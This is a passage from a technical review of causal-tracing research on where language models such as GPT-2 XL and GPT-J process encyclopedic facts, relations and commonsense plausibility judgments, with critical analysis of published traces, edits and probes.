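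The most direct comparison of the two word orders concerns how information reaches the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the prediction suffered. Subject information reached the last token in the same range of layers whether the subject began the prompt or came later. If the lookup happens before the information moves to the last token, word order can't push the lookup much deeper into the network, although it could still change what the MLP modules retrieve or how many of them take part.

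By contrast, blocking attention to the relation words did more damage, and over a wider range of layers, when they came before the subject. Geva and colleagues suspect that this is because the relation words then start the prompt. In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first token usually hurts the prediction substantially, whatever that token is. Reordering a prompt changes which words come first, so a simple comparison of subject-first and relation-first prompts mixes this first-token effect with any effect of the order of subject and relation. Putting the same neutral text in front of both versions would help to separate the two.

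Some evidence suggests that the representations of subject tokens depend on what comes before them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that predictions get worse when subject tokens cannot attend to a date in the prompt. The state at the end of "The capital of France" may therefore contain some of the question as well as a representation of France, and restoring it would restore both.

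Park and Jo found an early MLP site in LLaDA and Dream, which are diffusion models with two-way attention. The subject's states in these models can carry information about the relation even when the relation comes later in the prompt, so the early site does not require states that lack this information. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, and could have kept the site from that model.

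A prompt can also end with the subject, as in "Which city contains the Space Needle" without a question mark. The early and late sites then fall on the same token. A hidden-state trace can't separate them, because restoring the topmost state at that token recovers the clean prediction for any fact. Separate traces of MLP and attention outputs could still show effects at two depths. Such prompts would also test the hypothesis's claim that attention copies the subject's properties to a later token. With no later token to copy to, attention's strong effect in the upper layers should shrink.

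Evidence on questions and longer prompts is thin. Hase and colleagues traced GPT-J on natural questions, but reported the results only in relation to the success of edits. *Stochastic Chameleons* found that the trace for a question's subject kept its form when irrelevant context was added. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) traced prompts about the current year in question and continuation formats, and found no layer or token position consistent across them. Those prompts contained different worked examples, and the current year is not a property of a named subject, so the inconsistency may come from the kind of knowledge and not from the format. For chat formats, the nearest evidence is that Park and Jo used instruction-tuned versions of all four models, so instruction tuning evidently does not remove the early site.

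### Does the method itself create the early site?

A skeptic could accept every trace of GPT-2 XL and still deny that the early site says anything about recall. The argument runs as follows:

1. The noise enters only at the subject tokens. Earlier tokens have the same states in the clean and corrupted runs, and later tokens change only because they attend to the subject.
2. The answer depends on the subject, since the noise makes the answer less likely.
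3. The network produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the information that the noise destroyed must normally travel there from the subject tokens.
4. The last subject token is the first place where the whole name can be available, which makes it a natural place for later tokens to collect that information.
5. Clean states at the last subject token should therefore restore much of the answer, whatever the network does with the name there.

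When the subject is a single token, the conclusion is trivial in the lowest layers, because restoring the token's initial vector removes all the noise and recovers the full total effect before any layer has run.

With longer names, the argument even predicts a peak at middle depth. A clean state from the lowest layers contains only the last piece of the name, so restoring it helps little. A state from slightly higher layers contains the assembled name and helps a lot. By the upper layers, the later tokens have already received the subject's information, so restoring the subject comes too late. A network that assembled "Space Needle" at the name's last token, copied the name unchanged to the end of the prompt, and looked up the city there would have an early site in the middle layers of its hidden-state trace, although no recall takes place at the subject.

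The first and third premises follow from how left-to-right transformers work, and the second is a measured result. The fourth is weaker because later tokens can collect information from anywhere in the name, as they sometimes do in prompts such as the one about Windows Media Player. Concentration at the last token is therefore a real finding, though not a very surprising one.

Other experiments confirm that the map depends on what the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the task with John and Mary, they mostly missed the three heads that copy the correct name, but when they corrupted the two earlier names instead, nearly every combination of method and measure found all three. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that noise on the relation words moves the strongest effect to the last of those words. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large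 Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) traced the last prompt token in Mistral-7B-Instruct, using prompts such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". States at that token mattered from about layer 4 when the noise was on the relation, but only from about layer 16 when it was on the subject.

Meng and colleagues ruled out one crude version of the objection, that the early site simply marks the last corrupted token, by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token, where the MLP modules remained important. This result doesn't refute the skeptic's argument, because the word after the name usually carries little information about the subject, and most of the missing information still has to come from the name.

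### What the skeptic has to explain

The argument does not explain the MLP results. In the imaginary copying network, each layer only adds to the hidden state, which carries the name upward. Restoring MLP outputs while leaving the noisy name in place should therefore recover almost nothing, but in GPT-2 XL it recovers about a third of the total effect. The severed traces are also evidence against copying, since a copied name would have survived with the MLP modules frozen. The MLP modules must do something to the name that the later tokens depend on.

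The MLP modules might process the subject in a necessary way without recalling the fact. They could turn the fragments of "Space Needle" into a usable representation of the building, and the model could look up the city later, at the end of the prompt. Restoring either that representation or the retrieved city would raise the probability of "Seattle", so restoration windows and severing can't distinguish these possibilities. Causal tracing is therefore better evidence that MLP modules do necessary processing on the subject than that they recall the fact there.

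The peaks for hidden states, single MLP layers and windows of different sizes all fall between layers 15 and 17, close to the changeover in the severed traces. These results agree on depth, but they aren't fully independent because they all rely on noise. Replacement gives no clear peak for comparison. Zhang and Nanda restored only MLP outputs in their factual prompts, so their results can't be used to check the four-to-one ratio between MLP modules and attention.

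The best independent support comes from the zeroing and gradient checks that Park and Jo ran on the two diffusion models. Neither check adds noise at the subject, so the skeptic's first premise does not apply to them. But zeroing, like noise, can take a network off distribution, and the gradient result may not carry over to GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to single prompts in that model, the resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers.

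The skeptic's argument also applies to knowledge without a named subject. A researcher who adds noise to the verb of a commonsense sentence should expect to find a strong site at the verb, so finding one would not show that the model stores commonsense there. The share of the effect carried by MLP modules, and its depth, would be more informative, provided the researcher also traces encyclopedic facts in the same model with the same corruption, window and measure.

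## Does the location change from one relation to another?

The average trace of GPT-2 XL combines about 34 relations, such as where a company has its headquarters and which sport an athlete plays. If facts about headquarters peaked at different layers from facts about sports, the average would hide this. A separate question is whether the model processes the words that express the relation in a different place from the subject. It might do so even if every relation had its early site at the same depth.

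### Traces grouped by topic

No published set of traces seems to compare relations like these one by one. The original sample is too small to do so, with 1,000 prompts across 34 relations, or about 29 each. The relations also have different kinds of subjects, so if headquarters and sports peaked at different layers, the cause could be the difference between company names and personal names.

The closest study, *Beyond Individual Facts* (Burger, Hu and Le, 2024), groups facts by topic. Its dataset, DARC, contains about 122,000 statements on 34 concepts. Some concepts are levels of biological classification, in two series that start from the American crow and the domestic dog and widen to all animals, then to all organisms with complex cells. The others are parts of a whole: eleven organ systems of the human body and nine systems of a car. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the statements, and Burger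 and colleagues traced the ones that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, between 362 and 1,099 per concept.

For each concept, they ranked the 48 layers by the average effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. They then compared concepts by the Spearman correlation between their rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_l d_l^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of layers and *d* is the difference between a layer's ranks in the two traces. A value of 1 means that the layers are in the same order in both traces. The table gives average correlations for GPT-2 XL. When the row and column are the same category, the entry compares concepts within that category. The last column compares each category with a collection of facts from Meng and colleagues.

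| | Birds | Dogs | Organs | Cars | Original facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Dogs | | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Organs | | | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Cars | | | | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Burger and colleagues conclude that related categories share important regions, particularly in the biological classifications, but that finer subsets don't have their own regions. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The dog concepts resemble the bird concepts slightly more than they resemble one another. Organs and cars, which have little in common as topics, are more alike than the organ concepts are among themselves. (The paper's text swaps the within-category values for organs and cars. If the text is right, the same problem affects cars.) In GPT-2 Medium, all of these correlations are between 0.88 and 0.92, so the categories don't separate.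 For GPT-2 Large, three of the four within-category values are identical to those for the comparison with the original facts, which looks like a copying error.

A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that two traces peak at the same layer. If two traces rank all 48 layers identically except that the first- and eleventh-ranked layers are swapped, the correlation is still 0.99. Twenty of the 34 concepts peak at layer 4 or 5 and nine at layers 14 to 16, while the original facts peak at layer 17 in the same study. These two groups of concepts do not follow the classification. The American crow peaks at layer 5, the crow family at layer 16, the perching birds at layer 5 and birds in general at layer 15. Many concepts may have effects in both ranges, with small differences deciding which is higher, which would fit the very wide confidence intervals that Burger and colleagues report.

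The peaks are at lower layers than in the original result, but the topic may not be the cause. If Burger and colleagues kept the original ten-layer window, the window reaches its full width only at about layer 5, so an effect anywhere in the lowest layers would tend to appear around layer 5. The prompts also differ from the original ones. Many have ordinary words as subjects, and some may not require recall. One of the examples that Burger and colleagues gave GPT to show the format has "bronchi" as both the subject and the answer, so a model could complete it by repeating an earlier word.

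DARC also can't isolate the relation, because its statements about each concept cover many relations. The respiratory statements include one about what causes hypoxia and another about what surfactant does in the lungs. The dataset is therefore evidence that the depth of the MLP peak varies between sets of prompts, but not that it varies from one relation to another, such as from capitals to employers.

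### Noise on the relation words

To find where the model processes the relation, a researcher can add noise to the words that express it and leave the subject intact. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this in GPT-2 XL, using 1,207 statements from Meng and colleagues and their original noise level. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the same analysis with largely the same figures, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

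Wei and colleagues found strong effects in the lowest layers at the relation words and in the highest layers at the end of the prompt. Attention also had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last corrupted token, whereas adding noise to the subject had shown mainly an MLP effect there. In the severed traces, freezing the MLP modules reduced the effect of states in the lower and middle layers, as before. Freezing attention now mattered too, especially for layers 10 to 20. They conclude that the model stores knowledge about relations in its attention modules as well as its MLP modules.

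The result is good evidence that the model uses relation words differently from subjects, but weak evidence about storage. The effect's position is unsurprising, since adding noise to any informative words tends to produce a strong effect there. The severed traces show that a restored relation state needs later attention to affect the answer. That attention could be retrieving something stored in its own weights or using the relation to select what to read from the subject.

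It is also unclear what the traces measure. The 2023 paper defines the traced answer as the relation itself, although the noise is added to the relation words. The 2024 paper defines it as the model's prediction, which makes more sense.

Wei and colleagues also edited the same facts from two sides. An entity-side edit changes the answer to a prompt such as "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", while a relation-side edit changes the answer to "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". Logically, both edits make Manila a twin city of Lyon. The table gives their GPT-2 XL results for ROME, Meng and colleagues' method of rewriting one MLP layer. The last column is the average probability of the new answer minus that of the old one.

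| Side of the edit | Side of the test | New answer more likely than old | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Entity | 99.9% | 97.9 points |
| Entity | Relation | 96.1% | 0.17 points |
| Relation | Relation | 100.0% | 86.7 points |
| Relation | Entity | 27.9% | −3.7 points |

By success rate, entity edits carry over to the relation tests, but relation edits do not carry over to the entity tests. The differences in the last column suggest that neither carries over much, since the 96.1% success rate corresponds to an average difference of only 0.17 points. Another editing method succeeded on only 30% of the entity tests after entity edits but still scored 83% on the relation tests, so a high score on the relation tests is weak evidence that an edit has transferred.

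Wei and colleagues infer that the model stores entities and relations separately. A simpler explanation is that the two prompts require different outputs, one a city and the other a description of how two cities are connected. A model can compute these differently even if the answers express the same fact.

### Three steps of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues divide recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J into three steps. Their account could explain why noise on the subject and noise on the relation give different traces.

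1. **Subject enrichment.** MLP modules in the lower layers add many properties of the subject to the state at its last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted that state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Setting ten early MLP outputs to zero cut it by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.
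2. **Relation propagation.** Attention carries information from the relation words to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this route lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. The critical layers were lower than those in which subject information reaches the last token.
3. **Attribute extraction.** The last token, which now contains the relation, attends to the enriched subject and picks out the matching property. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token ranked the model's eventual answer first. The corresponding figure for MLP modules was 31%.

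In the extraction step, attention evidently selects a property rather than just copying the most prominent one. When attention ranked the answer first, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state.

On this account, noise on the subject damages the enrichment step, which depends on MLP modules. When the subject comes first, noise on the relation leaves the enriched subject intact but damages the information that determines which attribute the last token retrieves. Restoring a relation state then helps only if later attention can use it to retrieve that attribute from the subject, so freezing attention should do much more harm than it did in the original severed traces. Wei and colleagues found this greater harm, which the account explains without assuming that attention stores anything about relations.

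Some facts may still be stored in attention. In about 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights link a token in the subject's name directly to the answer. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, one head links "van" to "Amsterdam". These links look more like associations with parts of names than knowledge about a particular person, but they can produce correct answers.

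### Relations that a linear map can decode

The three steps leave open how the model gets from the enriched subject to the answer, and this could differ between relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula per relation could replace this part of the computation. If *s* is the subject's state at a middle layer and *F*(*s*) is the final state from which the model reads its answer, the formula is

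$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix *W* describes how small changes in the subject's state change the final state, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector *b* is the same for all subjects, and the constant β corrects for the fact that *W* tends to underestimate the changes. Hernandez and colleagues measure the map's faithfulness by how often it gives the same first token as the full model for new subjects.

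"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations and found faithfulness above 60% for almost half of them. The table shows some results for GPT-J. Ranges cover different wordings of the prompt.

| Relation | Subject-object pairs | Correct in GPT-J (average) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 80 | 71 | 92–93% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 16 | 84–87% |
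| Sport of an athlete | 318 | 244 | 78–81% |
| Occupation of a person | 821 | 132 | 41–46% |
| CEO of a company | 298 | 90 | at most 6% |

The differences are large between relations and small between wordings, which suggests that the relation matters here. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that GPT-J decodes some relations almost linearly and others, such as company CEOs, through a more complicated process that may span several layers.

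In the same study, the map for an athlete's sport worked well on states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then abruptly stopped working. This fits the severed traces of the same model, which placed recall in layers 3 to 8. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the higher layers at a name switch to predicting the next word and discard other information, so the abrupt stop probably doesn't mean that GPT-J has lost the fact. When they removed the relation words and the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept rising in the higher layers.

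A failed linear map is not evidence of a different location, because the company's state may contain the CEO's name in a form that no single matrix can extract. Hernandez and colleagues also used the map in reverse, to change a subject's state so that GPT-J would give another subject's answer. For almost all relations, this succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. The subject's state therefore seems to influence the answer even for many relations that the map describes poorly.

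Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give another reason to think the mechanism may be shared. They measured how strongly a subject's state promotes the model's answer after the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation. In OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, and it also predicted faithfulness in six other models. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals, which are readily associated with their countries, but 7.5% for fathers' names, which are seldom associated with their children. So relations may differ mainly in how prominent the answer is in the enriched subject, and not in how the model retrieves it.

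That explanation is incomplete, since a correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in rank unexplained. Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness for fathers, mothers and CEOs was 26 to 38 percentage points lower than their score predicted. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and almost every subject has a different one. Faithfulness for universities was 26 points higher than predicted, but this is partly an artifact of measuring only the model's first token, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation. Some of the apparent differences between relations therefore come from differences between their sets of answers.

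### Different wordings, different neurons

At a finer scale than layers, even two wordings of the same fact can have different locations. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for "knowledge neurons", the individual intermediate values inside MLP modules that contribute most to an answer. They found these neurons for several rephrasings of each fact, and called the fact inconsistent if the share of neurons that appeared for more than one rephrasing was below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods of finding the neurons, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2.

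The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but an experiment on the weights supports the distinction. Chen and colleagues erased the neurons they had found for one wording in LLaMA3-8B and tested the other wordings. The erasure almost never carried over for inconsistent facts, which scored 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent ones. They also found that the neurons for different wordings overlapped little for most facts across a variety of relations, so the effect is not limited to a few relations.

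Differences between relations are harder to interpret if the neurons also change when only the wording changes, because each relation usually has its own template. Comparing one template for capitals with one for employers then can't separate the effect of the relation from the effect of the wording. Showing that the relation has an effect beyond that of rephrasing would require several templates for each relation.

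But none of this contradicts a mid-layer site, because two wordings can use different neurons in the same layers, and causal tracing with a ten-layer window would not distinguish them. Chen and colleagues also weakened the attention to positions that normally receive a lot of it. The neurons for the current wording became less active, while those for other wordings hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention selects which neurons to use and does not store the fact. This fits the three-step account better than the claim that attention stores relations.

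### Do different traces imply different mechanisms?

One mechanism can produce different traces, so this variation doesn't by itself rule out a common mechanism for recalling facts. Suppose that enrichment adds an athlete's sport to the subject's state at layer 8 and the athlete's employer at layer 16, and that attention later extracts whichever one completes the prompt. The two relations would have MLP peaks at different layers, although the model uses the same three steps for both.

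Similar traces would be equally inconclusive, since noise on the subject can produce an early site under different mechanisms.

Components that work for many relations are more direct evidence that relations share a mechanism. Geva and colleagues found seven attention heads in GPT-2 XL that each extracted the answer in at least 10% of prompts, and the strongest associations in these heads' weights covered various relations. This supports a shared extraction step, though about a third of the prompts had no attention layer that ranked the answer first. The CEO and parent relations are the best candidates for a separate mechanism, since they remain hard to decode even after allowing for what the subject's state promotes. But their large sets of possible answers could also explain the difficulty.

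A more decisive test would disable parts of the network and check whether relations fail separately. If removing one set of layers destroyed recall of employers but not birthplaces, and removing another did the reverse, it would be hard to argue that both relations use the same route. The prompts should use the same people for both relations and put the name first, so that the model's states at the name are identical for "works for" and "was born in".

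## Where do traces place judgments of commonsense plausibility?

Much commonsense knowledge has no single expected answer whose probability a researcher could trace. "People eat" can end in "rice", "meat", "bread" or hundreds of other words, and whether a model assigns a higher probability to "meat" or "bread" doesn't show how much it has learned about eating.

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, avoided this problem by asking for a judgment instead of a completion. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL read a whole statement, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and label it True or False. The correct label is again a single word, so causal tracing works as before. MLP modules mattered at whichever word the noise corrupted, mostly in lower layers than for encyclopedic facts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that plausibility judgments are strongly causally related to early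 MLP layers. That seems right for the models they trained, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 stores commonsense in lower layers than facts, because the task, the answer format, the training and the corrupted word all differ from the original study.

The statements come from PEP3k, which contains 3,062 descriptions of physical events such as "A man swallows a paintball", and 20Q, which contains 5,096 statements that crowd workers wrote while playing Twenty Questions. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, 20Q marks "Furnishings make noise" as false, though a chair can creak.

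### Clear traces only after fine-tuning

Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL labeled 51.30% of the PEP3k validation statements and 51.87% of the 20Q ones correctly. The sets have 306 and 507 statements, so both scores are within one standard error of the 50% expected from guessing. Correcting for the model's bias toward one label raised the PEP3k score only to 52.94%. The traces had no recognizable pattern.

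Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 1,225 labeled statements from PEP3k or 2,006 from 20Q. Accuracy rose to 77.12% on PEP3k and about 75% on 20Q, and the traces became clear. They showed strong effects in the upper layers at the last token, as every trace does, and in the lower layers at the corrupted word.

Their explanation is that a model that guesses on the clean prompt also guesses on the corrupted one, which leaves nothing to recover. The choice of statements makes this worse. Like the original study, theirs traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly. A model rarely names the right city by picking a word at random, but it picks the right one of two labels half the time. Suppose that a model knows some of the labels and tosses a coin for the rest. If its accuracy is *p*, the share of lucky guesses among its correct answers is

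$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

By this estimate, guesses make up about 95% of the examples averaged in the PEP3k trace before fine-tuning and about 30% after it. The remaining guesses should lower the peak of the second trace without moving it.

A version of Mistral-7B failed in the opposite way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had it label statements about the meanings of Spanish words. It gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even when the statements were false, and restoring almost any state then seemed to produce the right answer. Poor performance made the trace uninformative in both cases, so the lack of a pattern in untrained GPT-2 XL is not evidence that its commonsense knowledge is spread over the network.

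Where a trace peaks is partly independent of how clear it is. Park and Jo's traces of encyclopedic facts, for example, peaked in the usual region even for the least confident third. Fine-tuning could therefore have strengthened a pattern that was too weak to see, though it could also have created the pattern.

### The peaks at the subject, verb and object

The original traces added noise only to the subject. A judgment of plausibility depends on every part of the statement, so Gupta and colleagues ran separate traces with noise on the subject, the verb and the object. The table gives the layer with the highest AIE on PEP3k:

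| Position | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 8 | 5 |
| Last verb token | 4 | 5 |
| Last object token | 12 | 12 |

The effects extend across neighboring layers. Averaged over windows of five layers, the effect in GPT-2 XL was highest in layers 2 to 6 for the subject, 3 to 7 for the verb and 9 to 13 for the object. The object trace also had a smaller peak in the lowest layers. On 20Q, the effects were also in the lower layers at the corrupted word, and they were stronger at its last token than at its first.

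Judgments of commonsense plausibility seem to depend on MLP modules, as encyclopedic facts do. In the severed traces, freezing these modules removed much of the effect in the lower layers. As with facts, this is good evidence that MLP modules matter, but weaker evidence that attention does not.

The depth differs from that of facts, but more for the subject and verb than for the object. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked at layer 15 for hidden states and layer 17 for MLP outputs. The subject and verb peaks are about ten layers earlier than either. The object peak is only three to five layers earlier, and the peaks for some wordings of a single fact about the Eiffel Tower differ by more than that. In GPT-2 Large, the object peak is a third of the way up the network, the same relative depth as the peak for facts in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues' contrast between early layers for commonsense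 and middle layers for facts therefore fits the subject and verb better than the object.

In GPT-2 Large, the verb peaks four layers below the subject, but in GPT-2 XL both peak at the same layer. The PEP3k figures for GPT-2 XL come from only about 236 correctly labeled statements, so a difference of a few layers may not mean much.

The token position is also different, since there are now three early sites instead of one. This is the least surprising of the results.

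### Why a common word might peak early

As the skeptic's argument predicts, a strong effect appeared at whichever word carried the noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge the credibility of sources, found the same pattern in a different task. The study added noise to words describing how an analyst had presented an estimate. Those words mattered in the lower layers, and the output position mattered in the upper layers. When a majority of other sources supported the analyst, the presentation hardly changed the model's own estimate, and the effect at those words fell almost to zero. The size of the lower-layer effect therefore depended on how much those words influenced the model's estimate.

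Word length could account for some of the difference in depth. In a hidden-state trace, restoring a single-token word like "oil" has its full effect before the first layer, whereas the tokens of a name like "Space Needle" must first be combined. An average over mostly short words should therefore peak at an earlier layer than an average over names, regardless of what information the model holds about either. The effect was stronger at the last token than at the first, so some of the words in these statements span several tokens. A fair comparison would match the commonsense words and the names by number of tokens.

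A ten-layer restoration window could also have shifted the subject and verb peaks in GPT-2 XL toward layer 5, as it may have in Burger and colleagues' traces. The peaks in GPT-2 Large are at other layers, so the window probably isn't the whole explanation.

Most of the concepts in that study peaked at layer 4 or 5 without any fine-tuning or labels, so a peak at layer 5 is not specific to plausibility judgments.

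Only the early site at the object could contain a judgment of plausibility. The state at "soil" is the same whether the statement continues with "absorbs oil" or "kicks a ball", so it can represent what soil is like but not whether the statement is plausible. The model can first assess the whole statement at the last token of the object, and in both models the object's peak is the deepest of the three. This would fit an account in which the lower layers prepare the meaning of each word and somewhat higher layers check whether the words go together. It would also make commonsense resemble the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described for facts. But two models and one dataset are limited evidence for this account.

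### Encyclopedic facts labeled True or False

If the answer format causes the early peaks, they should also appear when the model labels encyclopedic facts. Two studies have traced facts in this format, though neither used GPT-2.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B two labeled examples and then a statement to label, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They stored the hidden states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied these states one at a time into the run with "Chicago" and measured how far the model moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The states that mattered were at the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt.

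Du and colleagues did much the same with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using four labeled examples. One pair was "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They found effects at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. The object is "France" in both prompts, so the effect there must come from information about the city that reached that position through attention.

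The traces of "The Space Needle is in downtown" have no such site, because the prompt does not contain the answer. The True/False format therefore changes which token positions matter, even for encyclopedic facts. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent difference between commonsense and facts comes from labeling a statement rather than completing one.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model's states at the end of a statement represent whether it is true. To test this, they calculated the average difference between the states for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. They then added this difference to the states at the end of false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true ones, or the reverse.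 The score was 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones, which is strong evidence that the states at the end of the statement influence the label.

What these states represent is less certain. A direction calculated from likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. On the Spanish statements, true sentences are also usually more probable, which may explain the result. Commonsense plausibility is probably tied even more closely to sentence probability than facts about city locations are. A model could label "Tree kicks ball" False mainly because the word combination is unlikely, and a trace would not distinguish this from knowledge about trees.

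*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against choosing one token in advance as the place where the model judges truth, because the relevant position may vary from one statement to another. Many researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on the last token of a statement. Such probes also confidently classify tokens like "the" and "of" that appear before the statement has made any claim.

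The evidence on depth is indirect. Du and colleagues used their traces to choose where to read the model's judgment at the end of a statement. They chose layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 in Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, the highest layer in the group at the end of the statement. All three layers are slightly more than a third of the way up, so not every site falls in the lowest layers with this format. But these layers are for the end of the statement, and the nearest equivalent in the commonsense traces is the object, whose peak was never very early.

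The direct comparison seems to be missing. Both studies copied whole hidden states, so they don't show whether MLP modules or attention carried the effect. They also replaced the subject instead of adding noise, and used examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. A better test would fine-tune GPT-2 XL to label "The Space Needle is in Seattle" as True and "The Space Needle is in Boston" as False, then trace the subject with the noise and window Gupta and colleagues used. The case for an earlier commonsense site would be much stronger if the peak stayed near layer 17, but if it moved to about layer 5, the format or the training would be the likelier cause of the difference.

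### What fine-tuning may have added

GPT-2 XL could not label the statements until it was fine-tuned on over a thousand labeled examples. It may have already learned in its original training that soil absorbs liquids, and fine-tuning may have taught it to express this as "True". If so, the traces show where it processes knowledge from its original training.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning taught the model new associations between words and labels. A thousand statements are too few to teach a model about the physical world, but they may be enough to teach it that a statement about kicking is usually false if it mentions a tree, a house or another inanimate thing. An accuracy of 77% is consistent with such shortcuts. The traces would then show where a classifier detects these cues, which would naturally be in the lower layers at the words themselves.

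Du and colleagues provide weak evidence for the first possibility. They compared models before and after general training to follow instructions, and the traces hardly changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations between the two maps were between 0.98 and 1.00 on all seven sets of statements. These correlations mainly reflect the strongest sites, because every value in the lower half of the range was set to zero before the maps were compared. The original Llama model could already label the statements when given four examples, whereas GPT-2 XL's labels were no better than chance. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about training that creates an ability the model lacked.

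To separate the two possibilities, a researcher could fine-tune GPT-2 XL to answer "True" whenever the subject is on a randomly chosen list of words, and then trace those answers. If the early MLP site appeared again, it would not depend on commonsense. The researcher could also avoid labels by tracing a completion in the original model, without fine-tuning.

### Commonsense traced through completions

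Causal tracing can still use completions when a prompt has many correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied factual questions with several correct answers, which the model lists one after another. Tracing worked and showed that both the subject and the answers already given were important. For "People eat", a researcher could likewise add up the probabilities of "rice", "meat", "bread" and other acceptable words, and measure how much of the total each restoration recovers.

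*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) traced commonsense in completions that are whole phrases. The prompts come from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events and their causes and consequences. For example, the prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" has the expected answer "live happily ever after". The noise covers the whole description of the event, which is everything before the relation. A phrase has no single probability that is easy to follow, so the paper instead used the average of GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B ratings of how similar the model's output was to the expected answer.

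The study covered 100 prompts for each of 23 relations and counted the three highest-rated layers. These were mainly lower and middle layers for MLP outputs, but were scattered over most of the network for attention outputs. The paper concludes that commonsense knowledge, unlike factual knowledge, is dispersed over MLP and attention layers.

The method itself might produce this dispersion. The expected answers average 16 tokens, and most prompts have many other sensible endings, so the ratings are a noisy measure. This noise would scatter the three highest-rated layers even if every prompt had the same true peak. Because the corruption covers a whole clause, restoring the state at one token also leaves most of the event corrupted.

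The study's editing results also suggest that MLP and attention modules play unequal roles, with MLP modules mattering more. In GPT-J, an editing method succeeded on 60.3% of cases when it changed both MLP and attention weights, 58.5% when it changed only the MLP weights, and 18.8% when it changed only the attention weights. However, a weight that is easy to edit does not necessarily store the knowledge.

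If the result for MLP outputs is roughly right, it suggests that commonsense peaks in layers no lower than facts do when the model completes a sentence instead of labeling one. That would favor the labeling format as the explanation for the very early peaks in GPT-2. The comparison is too loose to confirm this because the paper does not name the traced model. Gupta and colleagues suggest running their own True/False traces on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX next.

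### Edits at the subject, verb and object

Gupta and colleagues used the traces to choose where to edit the fine-tuned models. They adapted MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting MLP weights in several adjacent layers, to target the last token of the subject, verb or object. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

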